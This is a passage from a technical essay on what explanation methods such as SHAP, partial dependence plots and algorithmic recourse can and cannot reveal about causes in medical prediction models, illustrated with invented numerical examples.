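*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes a weaker claim that applies to many more models. Individual weights in a neural network don't stand for anything in the world, unlike those in a simple weighted sum, which can each stand for one relationship. But the network as a whole can approximate something real, such as the average outcome for people with given features, and researchers can extract answers from it if they design the calculation for that purpose.

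They propose starting with a question about the world rather than with the model. Researchers write the question as a formula and check that a perfect model could answer it. Then they choose an explanation method, estimate the answer and calculate its uncertainty. Using a model for science in this way differs from auditing it. An auditor distrusts the model and may want to know how it reacts to a patient who could not exist, while a scientist who has already audited the model wants only those of its properties that correspond to something outside it.

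Their worked example uses the school grades of Portuguese pupils. A researcher wants to know what mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a given grade in Portuguese. A straight line fitted to that one feature has an average squared error of 16.0, compared with 8.9 for a neural network using all the recorded features. The researcher averages the network's outputs over the pupils at each Portuguese grade. The resulting curve is fairly certain between grades 8 and 17 on the 20-point scale, but very uncertain outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model, because equally good networks give different curves. The margins of error also rest on the assumption that the training method finds the right model on average, which can't be tested.

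This curve describes an association. It doesn't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades, and Freiesleben and colleagues say that such questions generally need a causal model. Their method here, a conditional partial dependence plot, also differs from the ordinary one in a way that matters for medicine, because it averages only over people who actually have the value x, using P(z | x) in place of P(z). In the invented hospital, it would show 25% for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones, even for the model that includes severity.

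So including the confounder isn't enough, because the result also depends on how the explanation averages. The conditional plot correctly describes patients as doctors currently treat them. Someone choosing a treatment policy needs the ordinary plot, which describes a hospital where treatment no longer depends on severity. Freiesleben and colleagues object to ordinary averaging in most scientific uses because it can create unrealistic combinations of features, but they accept Zhao and Hastie's result for cases that meet the back-door criterion.

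They also accept a causal reading when none of the features affects another and all of them cause the outcome, which is rare in a hospital. They accept it too when developers train a model on both ordinary and experimental data so that it keeps predicting accurately after interventions.

### Link uncertainty

In the philosophy paper *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Whether this model helps explain segregation in a real city depends on evidence about how people there choose their homes, not on how someone programs the model.

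Until that evidence exists, the model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, as Jensen (2026) puts it in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, a reply to Sullivan. Such an explanation describes one way the phenomenon could come about.

On this view, procalcitonin and an unfamiliar protein could have identical SHAP values in a sepsis model and still support different conclusions about the disease, because only procalcitonin has a body of research linking it to sepsis. Knowing exactly how the model used the unfamiliar protein wouldn't supply that evidence.

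The kind of evidence also matters, since a hundred studies could establish the protein as a marker of sepsis without showing that it causes sepsis. David Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, adds that even a well-established link can leave it unclear whether an explanation is about the model or the world. He recommends using structural causal models to make the assumptions explicit.

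In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) doubt that a strong link is enough even for understanding. Their example is AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A large amount of high-quality evidence connects it to real proteins, yet its predictions don't reveal the folding mechanism. They think explanation methods can help by showing what information a model has found in its data, but only as one step in a longer process.

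### Letting an experiment decide

In the process that Boge and Mosig describe, an explanation method first produces something a person can understand, such as a heatmap or a list of important features. Researchers combine this with what they already know to form a hypothesis about why the pattern exists. The hypothesis must make a prediction that could turn out false, and researchers must test it. Trying the model on more patients from the same dataset isn't an adequate test, because a peculiarity of that dataset may have misled the researchers. Boge and Mosig cite a framework for medical imaging that adds separate validation experiments for this reason.

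They illustrate the value of testing with scurvy. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, but the remedy kept failing for more than a hundred years after the British navy adopted it. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it less effective, and West Indian limes worked less well than Mediterranean lemons. These failures were evidence that the cure was a particular substance in fresh lemons, not citrus juice in general. The identification of vitamin C in the 1930s explained them.

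A useful test therefore has to distinguish between hypotheses that explain the existing evidence equally well. The potassium finding could mean that low potassium contributes to gangrene of the gallbladder, or that severe illness lowers potassium. Suppose a researcher gives each hypothesis a 50% chance. If another hospital trains a model and SHAP again ranks potassium highly, the probabilities stay at 50%, because both hypotheses predict that result. A trial that corrects low potassium early in the illness might have a 90% chance of finding a benefit if potassium contributes, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Finding a benefit would then raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, and finding none would lower it to about 10%.

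In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds for toxicity to human cells and for their ability to stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to predict these properties for about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, an explanation algorithm identified the part of the molecule that accounted for the high predicted activity. The team hypothesized that compounds sharing such a part would form a class of antibiotics.

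They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes the explanations had picked out. Compounds from one class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections of the skin and thigh in mice.

In these experiments, the researchers intervened by adding a compound and observed what happened to the bacteria, so the causal claim that the compound inhibits them doesn't depend on the neural network. The claim that the highlighted part of the molecule is responsible is narrower, and the direct test is to alter only that part. The network's training data also came from experiments, unlike hospital data, in which a patient's treatment can depend on how sick they were.

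### How much the explanation contributes

An obvious objection is that the causal conclusions in these examples rest entirely on something other than the explanations. In the invented hospital, anyone who knows that severity is the only confounder can calculate 17.5% and 25% from the table without a model or an explanation. The antibiotics would have worked just as well if the chemists had chosen them at random. The objection seems right about what justifies the causal conclusion, and Zhao and Hastie come close to conceding it when they insist on domain knowledge.

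The explanation can still give statistical help with a causal question, provided that someone has already justified the assumptions. A table is enough for two features, but 22 features with only two possible values each would produce more than four million combinations, far more than any hospital has patients. A flexible model can estimate outcomes for combinations with few patients by learning from similar ones, and the plot reduces those estimates to an answer about a single treatment.

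In the antibiotic study, the model and its explanations helped the team choose which compounds to test. The team tested 283, whereas testing all 12 million would have meant repeating the original screen about 300 times. Much of this help came from the model's predictions, which could have ranked the compounds without any explanation. Active compounds were concentrated in the classes the explanations highlighted, which suggests that the explanations were a good guide. But the team derived those classes from compounds with high predicted activity, so this result doesn't separate the explanations' contribution from that of the predictions. The explanations did clearly add a reason to treat certain compounds as a family, which gives chemists somewhere to look for further drugs.

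Carriero and colleagues could accept most of this, since they also regard explanations as a source of hypotheses. But the value of a hypothesis depends on who uses it and the consequences of a mistake. Suppose that one in a hundred proteins linked to a disease causes it, but that one in ten of those at the top of a model's explanation does. A laboratory that can run 30 experiments would expect to find three causes by testing proteins from the top of the explanation, and would probably find none by choosing at random. A doctor who chose treatments from the same list would target the wrong protein nine times out of ten.

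## The view that a causal model of the disease must come first

Carriero and colleagues and the statisticians who want to get more out of explanations all start with a prediction model and ask how useful its explanation is. In a position paper of March 2026, Karimi argues that researchers should instead start by looking for the structural causal model of the system they are asking about, and derive explanations from it. Karimi claims that explainable AI "is causality in disguise", and that researchers can't agree on which explanations are correct because they have neglected the causal model that would settle the matter.

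### Six questions and two theorems

Karimi sorts the questions that explainable AI tries to answer into three pairs.

| Subject | Question | Example from a sepsis ward |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? | Why do so many patients here have low blood pressure? |
| Data | What factors generate the data? | What produces the readings and the diagnoses? |
| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | How does the score respond to blood pressure? |
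| Model | How do its internal parts work? | What do the individual decision trees compute? |
| Decision | Why did this input lead to this output? | Why did this patient get a high score? |
| Decision | Why would another input lead to another output? | Would the score have been high at a pressure of 105? |

The pairs correspond to Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Observation is enough to answer the questions about data. The questions about the model concern interventions, and the questions about a decision concern counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

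A causal model can describe either a disease or a program. In a causal model of a neural network, the variables are the layers and outputs, and the code supplies every equation. Karimi writes f for the prediction model and M for the causal model of the world. Karimi treats questions about a program's internal workings as questions about the program's own causal model.

The two theorems concern M, the true causal model of the process that generated the data. According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone who has M can answer all six questions accurately and completely if there are no causal loops, unmeasured confounders or ill-defined background factors. According to the necessity theorem, anyone whose causal model differs from M, even in one equation, will get at least one of the six answers wrong.

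In the invented ward with 1,000 patients, a false causal model can fit the records and still be wrong about what a treatment would do. Suppose one analyst thinks that sepsis lowers blood pressure. In this model, 30% of patients get sepsis, and then 60% of those and 15% of the others develop low pressure. Another analyst thinks that low pressure brings on sepsis. In this model, 28.5% of patients have low pressure, and then 63% of those and 17% of the others get sepsis. Both models reproduce every count in the ward's records. But if a drug lowered everyone's pressure, 30% of patients would have sepsis under the first model and 63% under the second. Statisticians call such models Markov equivalent, and more data from the same ward would not show which is right.

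### How much follows from the definition

Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches the answer from the true causal model, M. It follows almost immediately that having M is sufficient for giving such answers, since anyone who has it can compute them.

The necessity theorem also requires the assumption that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. A model that differs from M must therefore answer at least one question differently from M, and that answer is wrong by definition. The ward example makes the assumption plausible, but the proof has no further steps and adds very little to it.

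The theorem is also weaker than the claim that every explanation needs a causal model of the disease. An analyst with the wrong model of sepsis must fail on at least one question, but that could be the question of what produces the diagnoses. An engineer who knows nothing about sepsis can still find out how the score responds to blood pressure by changing the reading and rerunning the program.

Karimi's longer proof changes the meaning of Y partway through, from the model's output to the outcome in patients. To address how a model turns inputs into outputs, it starts with a function from inputs X to outputs Y. It then gives confounding and reverse causation as reasons why data on X and Y don't reveal P(Y | do(X)). These do make it hard to learn what causes sepsis, but they don't affect a program's output, which depends only on its features. The proof therefore doesn't show that anyone must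 understand sepsis before explaining a sepsis score. Karimi's case is much stronger for questions about patients.

For those questions, the assumption of no unmeasured confounders is a serious limitation. In the simulated kidney hospital, nobody had recorded diabetes, so a team building a causal model from the recorded features could easily have drawn an arrow from insulin to kidney disease. Karimi gives the same warning in a footnote, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, says the assumption can be unrealistic. Hospital records leave out many things that influence both treatment and outcome, such as how frail the patient looked to the doctor.

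Karimi anticipates several of these objections. Karimi answers the charge of circularity by saying that the theorems define an ideal, comparable to the Bayes optimal classifier, which is the best predictor anyone could build from a given set of features. Researchers never have that predictor, but they can try to get closer to it. Karimi also concedes that the proposal replaces one hard problem with another. Hidden confounders and Markov equivalence make a causal model hard to discover, and the number of patients needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. Karimi still thinks it is better to work on this problem openly than to keep inventing explanation methods without a way to judge them. In practice, researchers would start with partial causal models based on medical knowledge, refine them with users, and test how much the conclusions depend on the doubtful parts.

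The comparison with the Bayes optimal classifier is only partly convincing. Developers can tell which of two predictors is better by checking both against the outcomes of new patients, but the two causal models of the ward would do equally well on that test. Only an experiment or prior knowledge of sepsis could distinguish them, so researchers can measure progress toward the true causal model only where they already have some causal evidence.

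Karimi also makes the larger concession that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the need for a causal model depends on what people intend to do with the answer. Carriero and colleagues hold a similar view. The practical case for Karimi's view therefore rests mostly on situations where someone will act on the explanation.

### Advice that lowers the score and advice that lowers the risk

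Computer scientists use the term recourse for advice on how to get a different result from a model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against taking this advice directly from counterfactual explanations. In their example, a bank lends to people whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. A counterfactual explanation would list a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of only $10,000 is enough. It would bring the applicant's salary to $85,000 and balance to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

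In other cases, the advice may not work at all. Rice farmers who move uphill because a model predicts better yields at higher altitude will also face lower temperatures, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the listed features is guaranteed to produce the listed values only if those features don't affect any others.

Causal recourse searches for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of feature values. It uses a structural causal model to work out how that action would change the person's other features. The calculation infers the person's background factors from their record, applies the action, and recomputes everything that depends on it. It should also reflect how the action works. A dose of insulin, for example, adds to a patient's insulin level while the body keeps regulating it, so the calculation should add the dose rather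 than fix the level. The method needs a complete and correct causal model with no hidden confounders.

Even with such a model, causal recourse aims to change only the output. Take an invented score for the risk of a heart attack:

score = 0.5 × (BMI − 25) + 1 if the patient takes a statin.

Body mass index (BMI) measures weight relative to height, and statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and help prevent heart attacks. The model adds a point for statins because doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk, and the data don't include cholesterol. A score above 3.5 counts as high risk. A patient with a BMI of 31 who takes a statin scores 4. Suppose the patient's actual ten-year risk would be as follows.

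| Action | Score | Actual risk of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 15% |
| Stop the statin | 3 | 20% |
| Lose two BMI points | 3 | 13% |

Either action brings the score below the threshold, and a counterfactual explanation could list either. Stopping the statin is easier than losing about six kilograms, so a search for the least effort would select it. Causal recourse would also select it, because stopping the statin doesn't change the patient's BMI and lowers the score exactly as predicted. Causal recourse accounts for how features affect each other (as do causal Shapley values, a version of SHAP that uses a causal graph), but its target is still the model's output.

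König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, change the target. They distinguish acceptance, which is a favourable output, from improvement, which is a favourable outcome. For an action a and a patient with features x, the two methods require

- causal recourse: P(favourable output | x, do(a)) ≥ target
- improvement-focused recourse: P(favourable outcome | x, do(a)) ≥ target

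and each picks the cheapest action that qualifies. If the target is at least an 86% chance of avoiding a heart attack, only losing weight qualifies. König and colleagues prove that their method recommends acting only on causes of the outcome. That restriction alone would not protect this patient, since the statin is a cause of the outcome. The method rejects stopping it because it estimates the effect on the patient's risk, and the risk goes up.

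Their own example is a hospital that uses a model to admit visitors who probably don't have Covid. A visitor could suppress a cough with cough drops and get in while still infected, whereas vaccination would lower the risk of infection. They compared the methods on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. In the three where some features were effects of the outcome, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse changed the model's output but almost never improved the outcome. Improvement-focused recourse reliably improved it, although the recommended actions took more effort. In the simulations, improvement-focused recourse had correct causal knowledge, which is rare in practice. The version for individuals needs a full structural causal model. A less precise version for groups of similar people needs the causal graph and assumes there are no unobserved confounders.

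A loan applicant might be happy to get the money whether or not their risk of default changes, but a patient gains nothing from a lower score if the risk stays the same, unless the score controls access to something. Improvement is therefore the natural target in medicine. König and colleagues still see a use for ordinary counterfactual explanations when someone wants to contest a decision. A visitor turned away because the model associates their country of origin with Covid needs to know about that association, which advice to get vaccinated would not reveal.

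Advice that only changes the output may also stop working when developers retrain the model. If many patients stopped their statins, the group without statins would contain more high-risk people, and a retrained model might classify those patients as high risk again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) proves that advice remains valid after retraining if knowing that someone followed it adds no information about the outcome beyond their new features. The statin advice fails this condition, because a patient who has just stopped a statin probably has higher cholesterol than one who never needed it. In the paper's simulations, improvement-focused advice remained valid in a wide range of settings, while advice from the other two methods often failed. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) instead accounts for retraining when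 computing the advice, using algorithms that settle on recommendations that stay stable as people act on them.

### Predicting risk under a named treatment

Medical statisticians have their own method for turning predictions into decisions, called prediction under intervention. They build a model that estimates a patient's risk with and without a particular treatment. For features X, treatment A and outcome Y, this model estimates E[Y | X, do(A = a)], whereas an ordinary model estimates E[Y | X, A = a], the average outcome among similar patients who happened to receive that treatment.

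Typing a new value into an ordinary risk calculator does not show what would happen if a patient's value were changed. Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, use the example of an equation that predicts kidney failure partly from the ratio of albumin to creatinine, two substances measured in urine. Entering a lower ratio gives a lower risk, but that figure comes from patients who already had a low ratio and may differ in other ways. Lowering a patient's ratio also takes time, during which the risk continues to accumulate. The ratio may also not be a cause of kidney failure.

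Many useful models don't need to answer causal questions. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, respond to an article warning that prediction models without a causal basis may be useless or even do harm. They call this overstated because such models are meant to estimate how likely an outcome is. A hospital can use that estimate to decide whom to monitor more closely. But as *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* points out, the hospital can't infer from a high risk that a particular drug will help. Most models in the field this review covers predict outcomes only under the care that patients already receive.

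The best data for prediction under intervention come from randomised trials. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* also allows ordinary patient records if researchers adjust properly for confounders. This requires the same conditions as the back-door formula, but they have to hold only for the treatment. Researchers also have to decide when follow-up begins and how to handle patients who stop the treatment or die of something else. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, a study of prostate cancer, estimates what patients' risk would be without treatment and warns that this requires untestable causal assumptions.

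Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 4 million people in the UK to develop the method in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*. British doctors use the QRISK calculator to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and to help decide on treatments such as statins. Like most risk calculators, it can't compare a person's risk with and without a treatment. In ordinary risk models, the coefficient for blood pressure drugs often has the wrong sign, for the same reason that the invented score adds a point for statins.

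A simple remedy is to replace that coefficient with the drug's effect measured in trials. This works at the first visit but can fail at the next. Suppose a patient with a systolic pressure of 140 has a 10% risk, and a drug would reduce the risk by a fifth, entirely by lowering the pressure to 130. The model correctly predicts 8% with the drug. At the next visit, the doctor enters the drug and the new pressure. The model takes off a fifth for each and gives 6.4%, counting the same benefit twice. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use the pressure from before treatment.

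That solution becomes impractical when there are many treatments, and most records don't show whether someone has changed their diet or started exercising. Another version of the model therefore represents each intervention through the risk factors it changes, such as blood pressure or weight, and gives those factors causal coefficients. This assumes that the same drop in blood pressure brings the same benefit whichever intervention causes it. The fixed coefficients made the predictions less accurate, with an average gap of about 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk.

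The final version reduced the gap to 0.1 points by separating the two tasks. One component is an ordinary prediction model that estimates the patient's risk at the first visit. The other uses causal effects to calculate how later changes alter that risk. For the patient on a statin, the first component could keep the extra point, because taking a statin indicates higher risk. The second would use a separate number for the statin's effect and raise the estimate if the patient stopped taking it.

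The small gap shows that the predictions matched what happened to patients under the care they received, but it can't show that the estimates for the treatments they didn't receive were right. Those estimates depend on the trial evidence and the causal graph. Sperrin and colleagues leave open whether the conditions they list for the risk-factor version are sufficient.

### Why one causal variable doesn't make the others causal

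Carriero and colleagues think that in prediction under intervention, the causal assumptions can hold for only one variable, usually the treatment. The simple remedy for blood pressure drugs shows why. The drug's coefficient comes from trials that assigned the drug at random, but the coefficients for age, weight and smoking, which nobody assigned at random, still come from patient records. Low body weight, for example, might predict higher risk because serious illness makes people lose weight.

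Correcting the treatment's coefficient can make the other coefficients harder to interpret. In the invented score, the extra point for statins partly stands in for high cholesterol. If developers replace that point with the drug's protective effect and refit the model, other features associated with high cholesterol, such as BMI, may partly stand in for cholesterol instead, and their coefficients will change. A SHAP chart would then show statins and BMI on the same scale, although only the number for statins has experimental support.

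The limit of one variable isn't absolute. Sperrin and colleagues give causal coefficients to several risk factors at once, but they need separate evidence for each factor and a causal graph showing how the factors affect one another.

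## What the common explanation methods compute

A SHAP chart divides a model's output among its features, but researchers do this in several ways, so two charts of the same output can disagree. Some versions measure only how the output changes when someone edits the model's input, while others also reflect correlations between features across patients. An example with invented numbers for the smoker's stained fingers shows how much the results can differ.

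Let T be a person's tobacco exposure, S the yellow staining on their fingers, and Y the damage to their lungs. As before, tobacco causes both the staining and the damage, and staining does not affect the lungs. T and S are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The damage is Y = 2.5T plus random noise.

A hospital trains a model to predict Y from staining S, the only input it has recorded. People with staining S have an average tobacco exposure of 0.8S, so the best prediction is 2.5 × 0.8S, and the model learns f = 2S. Later the hospital surveys its patients about tobacco exposure T, so analysts can include T in an explanation even though the model doesn't use it. The average output is 0 and a patient with S = 1 and T = 1 gets an output of 2, so an attribution has to divide those 2 points between S and T.

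### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's output and the average output. Imagine an analyst who learns the patient's features one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected output when the analyst learns it, which can depend on what the analyst knew already. The Shapley value therefore averages over every possible order:

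φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)].

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over all n! orders, K is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(K) is the expected output when the analyst knows only the features in K. The shares always add up to the whole payoff. Two features have only two orders, so

φ_S = ½[v(S) − v(∅)] + ½[v(S, T) − v(T)],

and the formula for T is the same with the letters swapped.

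The rule doesn't say how to calculate v. Most programs can't run with an entry missing, so someone has to decide what to put in place of the features that the analyst doesn't know yet. Interventional SHAP takes those values from patients in general, whatever the known features are. Observational SHAP takes them only from patients who share the known features:

- interventional: v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_rest)]
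- observational: v(K) = E[f(X) | X_K = x_K]

where x_K stands for the patient's known values and X_rest for the features still unknown.

For the patient with stained fingers, both versions give v(∅) = 0, v(S) = 2 and v(S, T) = 2, because the model uses only S. They differ in v(T), the expected output when the analyst knows only the tobacco exposure. Interventional SHAP fills in the staining of patients in general, which averages 0, so v(T) = 0. Observational SHAP fills in the staining of people with the same tobacco exposure, which averages 0.8, so v(T) = 1.6. The share for staining is ½ × 2 + ½ × (2 − 0) = 2 in the interventional version and ½ × 2 + ½ × (2 − 1.6) = 1.2 in the observational one. Tobacco gets the rest, 0 and 0.8 respectively.

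So observational SHAP gives 40% of the credit to a variable that the program never reads. The two versions agree only if the features are independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, and features in medical records rarely are.

### Setting the input and setting the patient

Neither division matches what would happen in the patient's lungs. Adding one unit of staining with dye would not change Y, while adding one unit of tobacco exposure would change it by 2.5. The name "interventional" makes this easy to miss.

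Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally when they introduced it in 2017. That version is hard to compute, so they approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional version is the right definition. They describe a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where the two features are always equal and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, observational SHAP gives each feature 0.25, even though changing x₂ would not change the output. Interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

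Janzing and colleagues justify this with Pearl's do-operator, but they apply it to the program. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values that someone plugs into the algorithm. The two are normally equal. In the hypothetical intervention, an analyst overwrites some of the plugged-in values and leaves everything else alone, which gives

E[output | do(X_K = x_K)] = E[f(x_K, X_rest)].

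The right-hand side is the interventional v(K). A footnote in the paper specifies that Y is the system's output, not a property of the external world. In the finger example, do(S = 1) means typing a 1 into the staining field. The calculation doesn't require knowing how staining, tobacco and lung damage affect one another, so it can't show how they do.

The SHAP software has an "interventional" setting, which its documentation describes as handling dependent features by "the rules dictated by causal inference". That description is accurate for the model's inputs and outputs, but a clinician could easily think it refers to treating patients.

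Interventional SHAP can still match effects in the world if the model has learned the right relationship. For a single feature, the interventional v is the quantity a partial dependence plot shows, so the same back-door conditions apply. Suppose the hospital retrains its model with tobacco exposure (T) as a second feature. Staining adds nothing to a prediction that already uses T, so the new model learns f = 2.5T. For the same patient, the numbers are as follows.

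| | First model (f = 2S): staining | First model: tobacco | New model (f = 2.5T): staining | New model: tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Observational SHAP | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Change in lung damage per unit | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Interventional SHAP describes both models correctly, but its numbers equal the effects on the lungs only for the new one. The improvement comes from the tobacco survey, and an analyst couldn't tell from the two charts which one matches the disease. Observational SHAP still gives staining a point, although neither the new model nor the disease depends on it.

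The choice of comparison group also changes the numbers. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of dying within fifteen years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are correct. In the finger example, if the comparison group contains only people with the patient's tobacco exposure, for whom the model's average output is 1.6, staining's share falls from 2 to 0.4.

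### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional and observational SHAP suit different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, which the team included only in the explanation. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Observational SHAP gave it some of the credit that would otherwise have gone to the other features, because it correlates with them. Observational SHAP could therefore help an auditor who suspects that a model is using permitted features as a stand-in for a forbidden one, though the paper notes that checking the correlations directly would also work.

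In the interventional chart of the mortality model, higher systolic pressure lowers the predicted risk of death. For a linear model, each interventional share is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's weight times its difference from the average, so the chart represents the model's weights correctly. It does not show that raising a patient's blood pressure would prolong their life.

Chen and colleagues studied a case where people care about the model itself, using loan records from the company LendingClub. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with the average value, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. That result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly the feature's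 interventional SHAP value. The test measured only the prediction, so it doesn't show that any applicant would have become more likely to repay, which is the same gap that König and colleagues found between acceptance and improvement.

In the remaining test, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that keeps only a few features. Both versions of SHAP ranked the 40 genes higher than chance would, and the observational version found more of them at each point in the list. When several genes rise and fall together, the Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, which may include the true cause. Observational SHAP spreads credit across the group, so the dropped genes can still receive some.

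An elastic net did about as well without observational SHAP. This model tends to share weight among correlated features, and with interventional SHAP it recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso did. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. The advantage therefore came from spreading credit among correlated genes, which can be done without observational SHAP.

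This is the paper's best evidence that an attribution can help someone find causes, but the simulation's conditions were favourable. All 40 causes were in the dataset, no hidden factor affected both the genes and the response, and the response couldn't affect the genes. In a real patient, the disease or an earlier treatment may change gene activity. Observational SHAP is "true to the data" in the sense that it follows correlations, so it would spread credit to those changes as readily as to causes, just as it gave more credit to stained fingers than to tobacco.

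*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation, describes a less favourable simulation. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues generated records for 10,000 customers, trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription, and compared the SHAP values with the true effects. Lundberg, who helped create SHAP, co-wrote the article.

| Feature | SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
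|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Raise the prediction | None (encountering bugs lowers renewal) |
| Discount | Lowers the prediction | Small increase |
| Advertising | Raises the prediction | None |
| Regional economy | Raises the prediction | Increase, close to the SHAP values |

The errors for bugs and discounts are due to an unrecorded confounder, how much the customer needs the product. The error for advertising is more worrying because it occurred even though the data included all of advertising's confounders. The training method favours simple models, and advertising summarised several real causes in one number, so the model used it in place of them. Dillon and colleagues corrected the error with a method designed for causal questions. They predicted advertising and renewal separately from advertising's confounders, then checked whether the leftover variation in the two was correlated.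 They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. SHAP got the economy right because that feature was largely independent of the other features and of anything unrecorded.

### Adding causal knowledge to the shares

If ordinary SHAP ignores how features affect one another in patients, an obvious remedy is to supply that information. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v(K) as the expected output after an intervention on the real features:

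v(K) = E[f(X) | do(X_K = x_K)].

The formula looks like that of Janzing and colleagues, but here the intervention also changes whatever the known features affect. Setting a person's tobacco exposure to 1 raises their expected staining to 0.8, so v(T) = 1.6 for the hospital's first model. The shares are therefore 1.2 for staining and 0.8 for tobacco, the same as with observational SHAP.

The two methods agree here only because tobacco causes staining. If a gene caused both and neither affected the other, setting T would not change S, and causal Shapley values would return to 2 and 0. Observational SHAP would stay at 1.2 and 0.8 because it depends only on the correlation. Bucur (2025), who worked on the original paper, compares four causal graphs in a presentation. Observational SHAP splits the credit evenly in all four, while causal Shapley values do so in only two.

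Heskes and colleagues use a model of bicycle rentals in Washington to show why someone might want an explanation to include a feature's indirect effects. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and 6,200 for one in December, both at about 13°C. Ordinary interventional SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, based on the temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, which affects the temperature, so they could reflect that 13°C is cool for October and mild for December.

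An asymmetric version gives the earliest cause full credit for everything that follows from it. For the first hospital model, it gives tobacco 1.6 and staining 0.4. The 1.6 is a real causal effect on the model's output, since one more unit of tobacco would stain the fingers by another 0.8 and raise the output by 1.6. But the lung damage would rise by 2.5. Heskes and colleagues write at one point that each contribution aims to estimate the "total effect of that feature on the target". That can hold only if the model reproduces the causal process behind the target. Their formula divides the model's output, however much correct causal knowledge goes into the formula. For the retrained model, f = 2.5T, causal Shapley values and ordinary interventional SHAP both give tobacco 2.5 and staining 0.

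The method also needs information that the data can't supply. Users have to put the features into at least a rough causal order and say whether features at the same stage affect one another or share a hidden cause.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge for a different purpose, removing the false associations that arise from colliders. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose follows

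G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A glucose reading of 140 then means a 99.9% chance of diabetes if C was 30, but only about 2% if C was 100, because a large breakfast is enough to explain the reading. Observational Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the risk of diabetes, in the same way that blood pressure tablets seemed to protect against sepsis.

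Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the other features as set from outside, while still treating the feature under study as observed. For a feature i and a set K of others, the contribution becomes

E[Y | Xᵢ, do(X_K)] − E[Y | do(X_K)].

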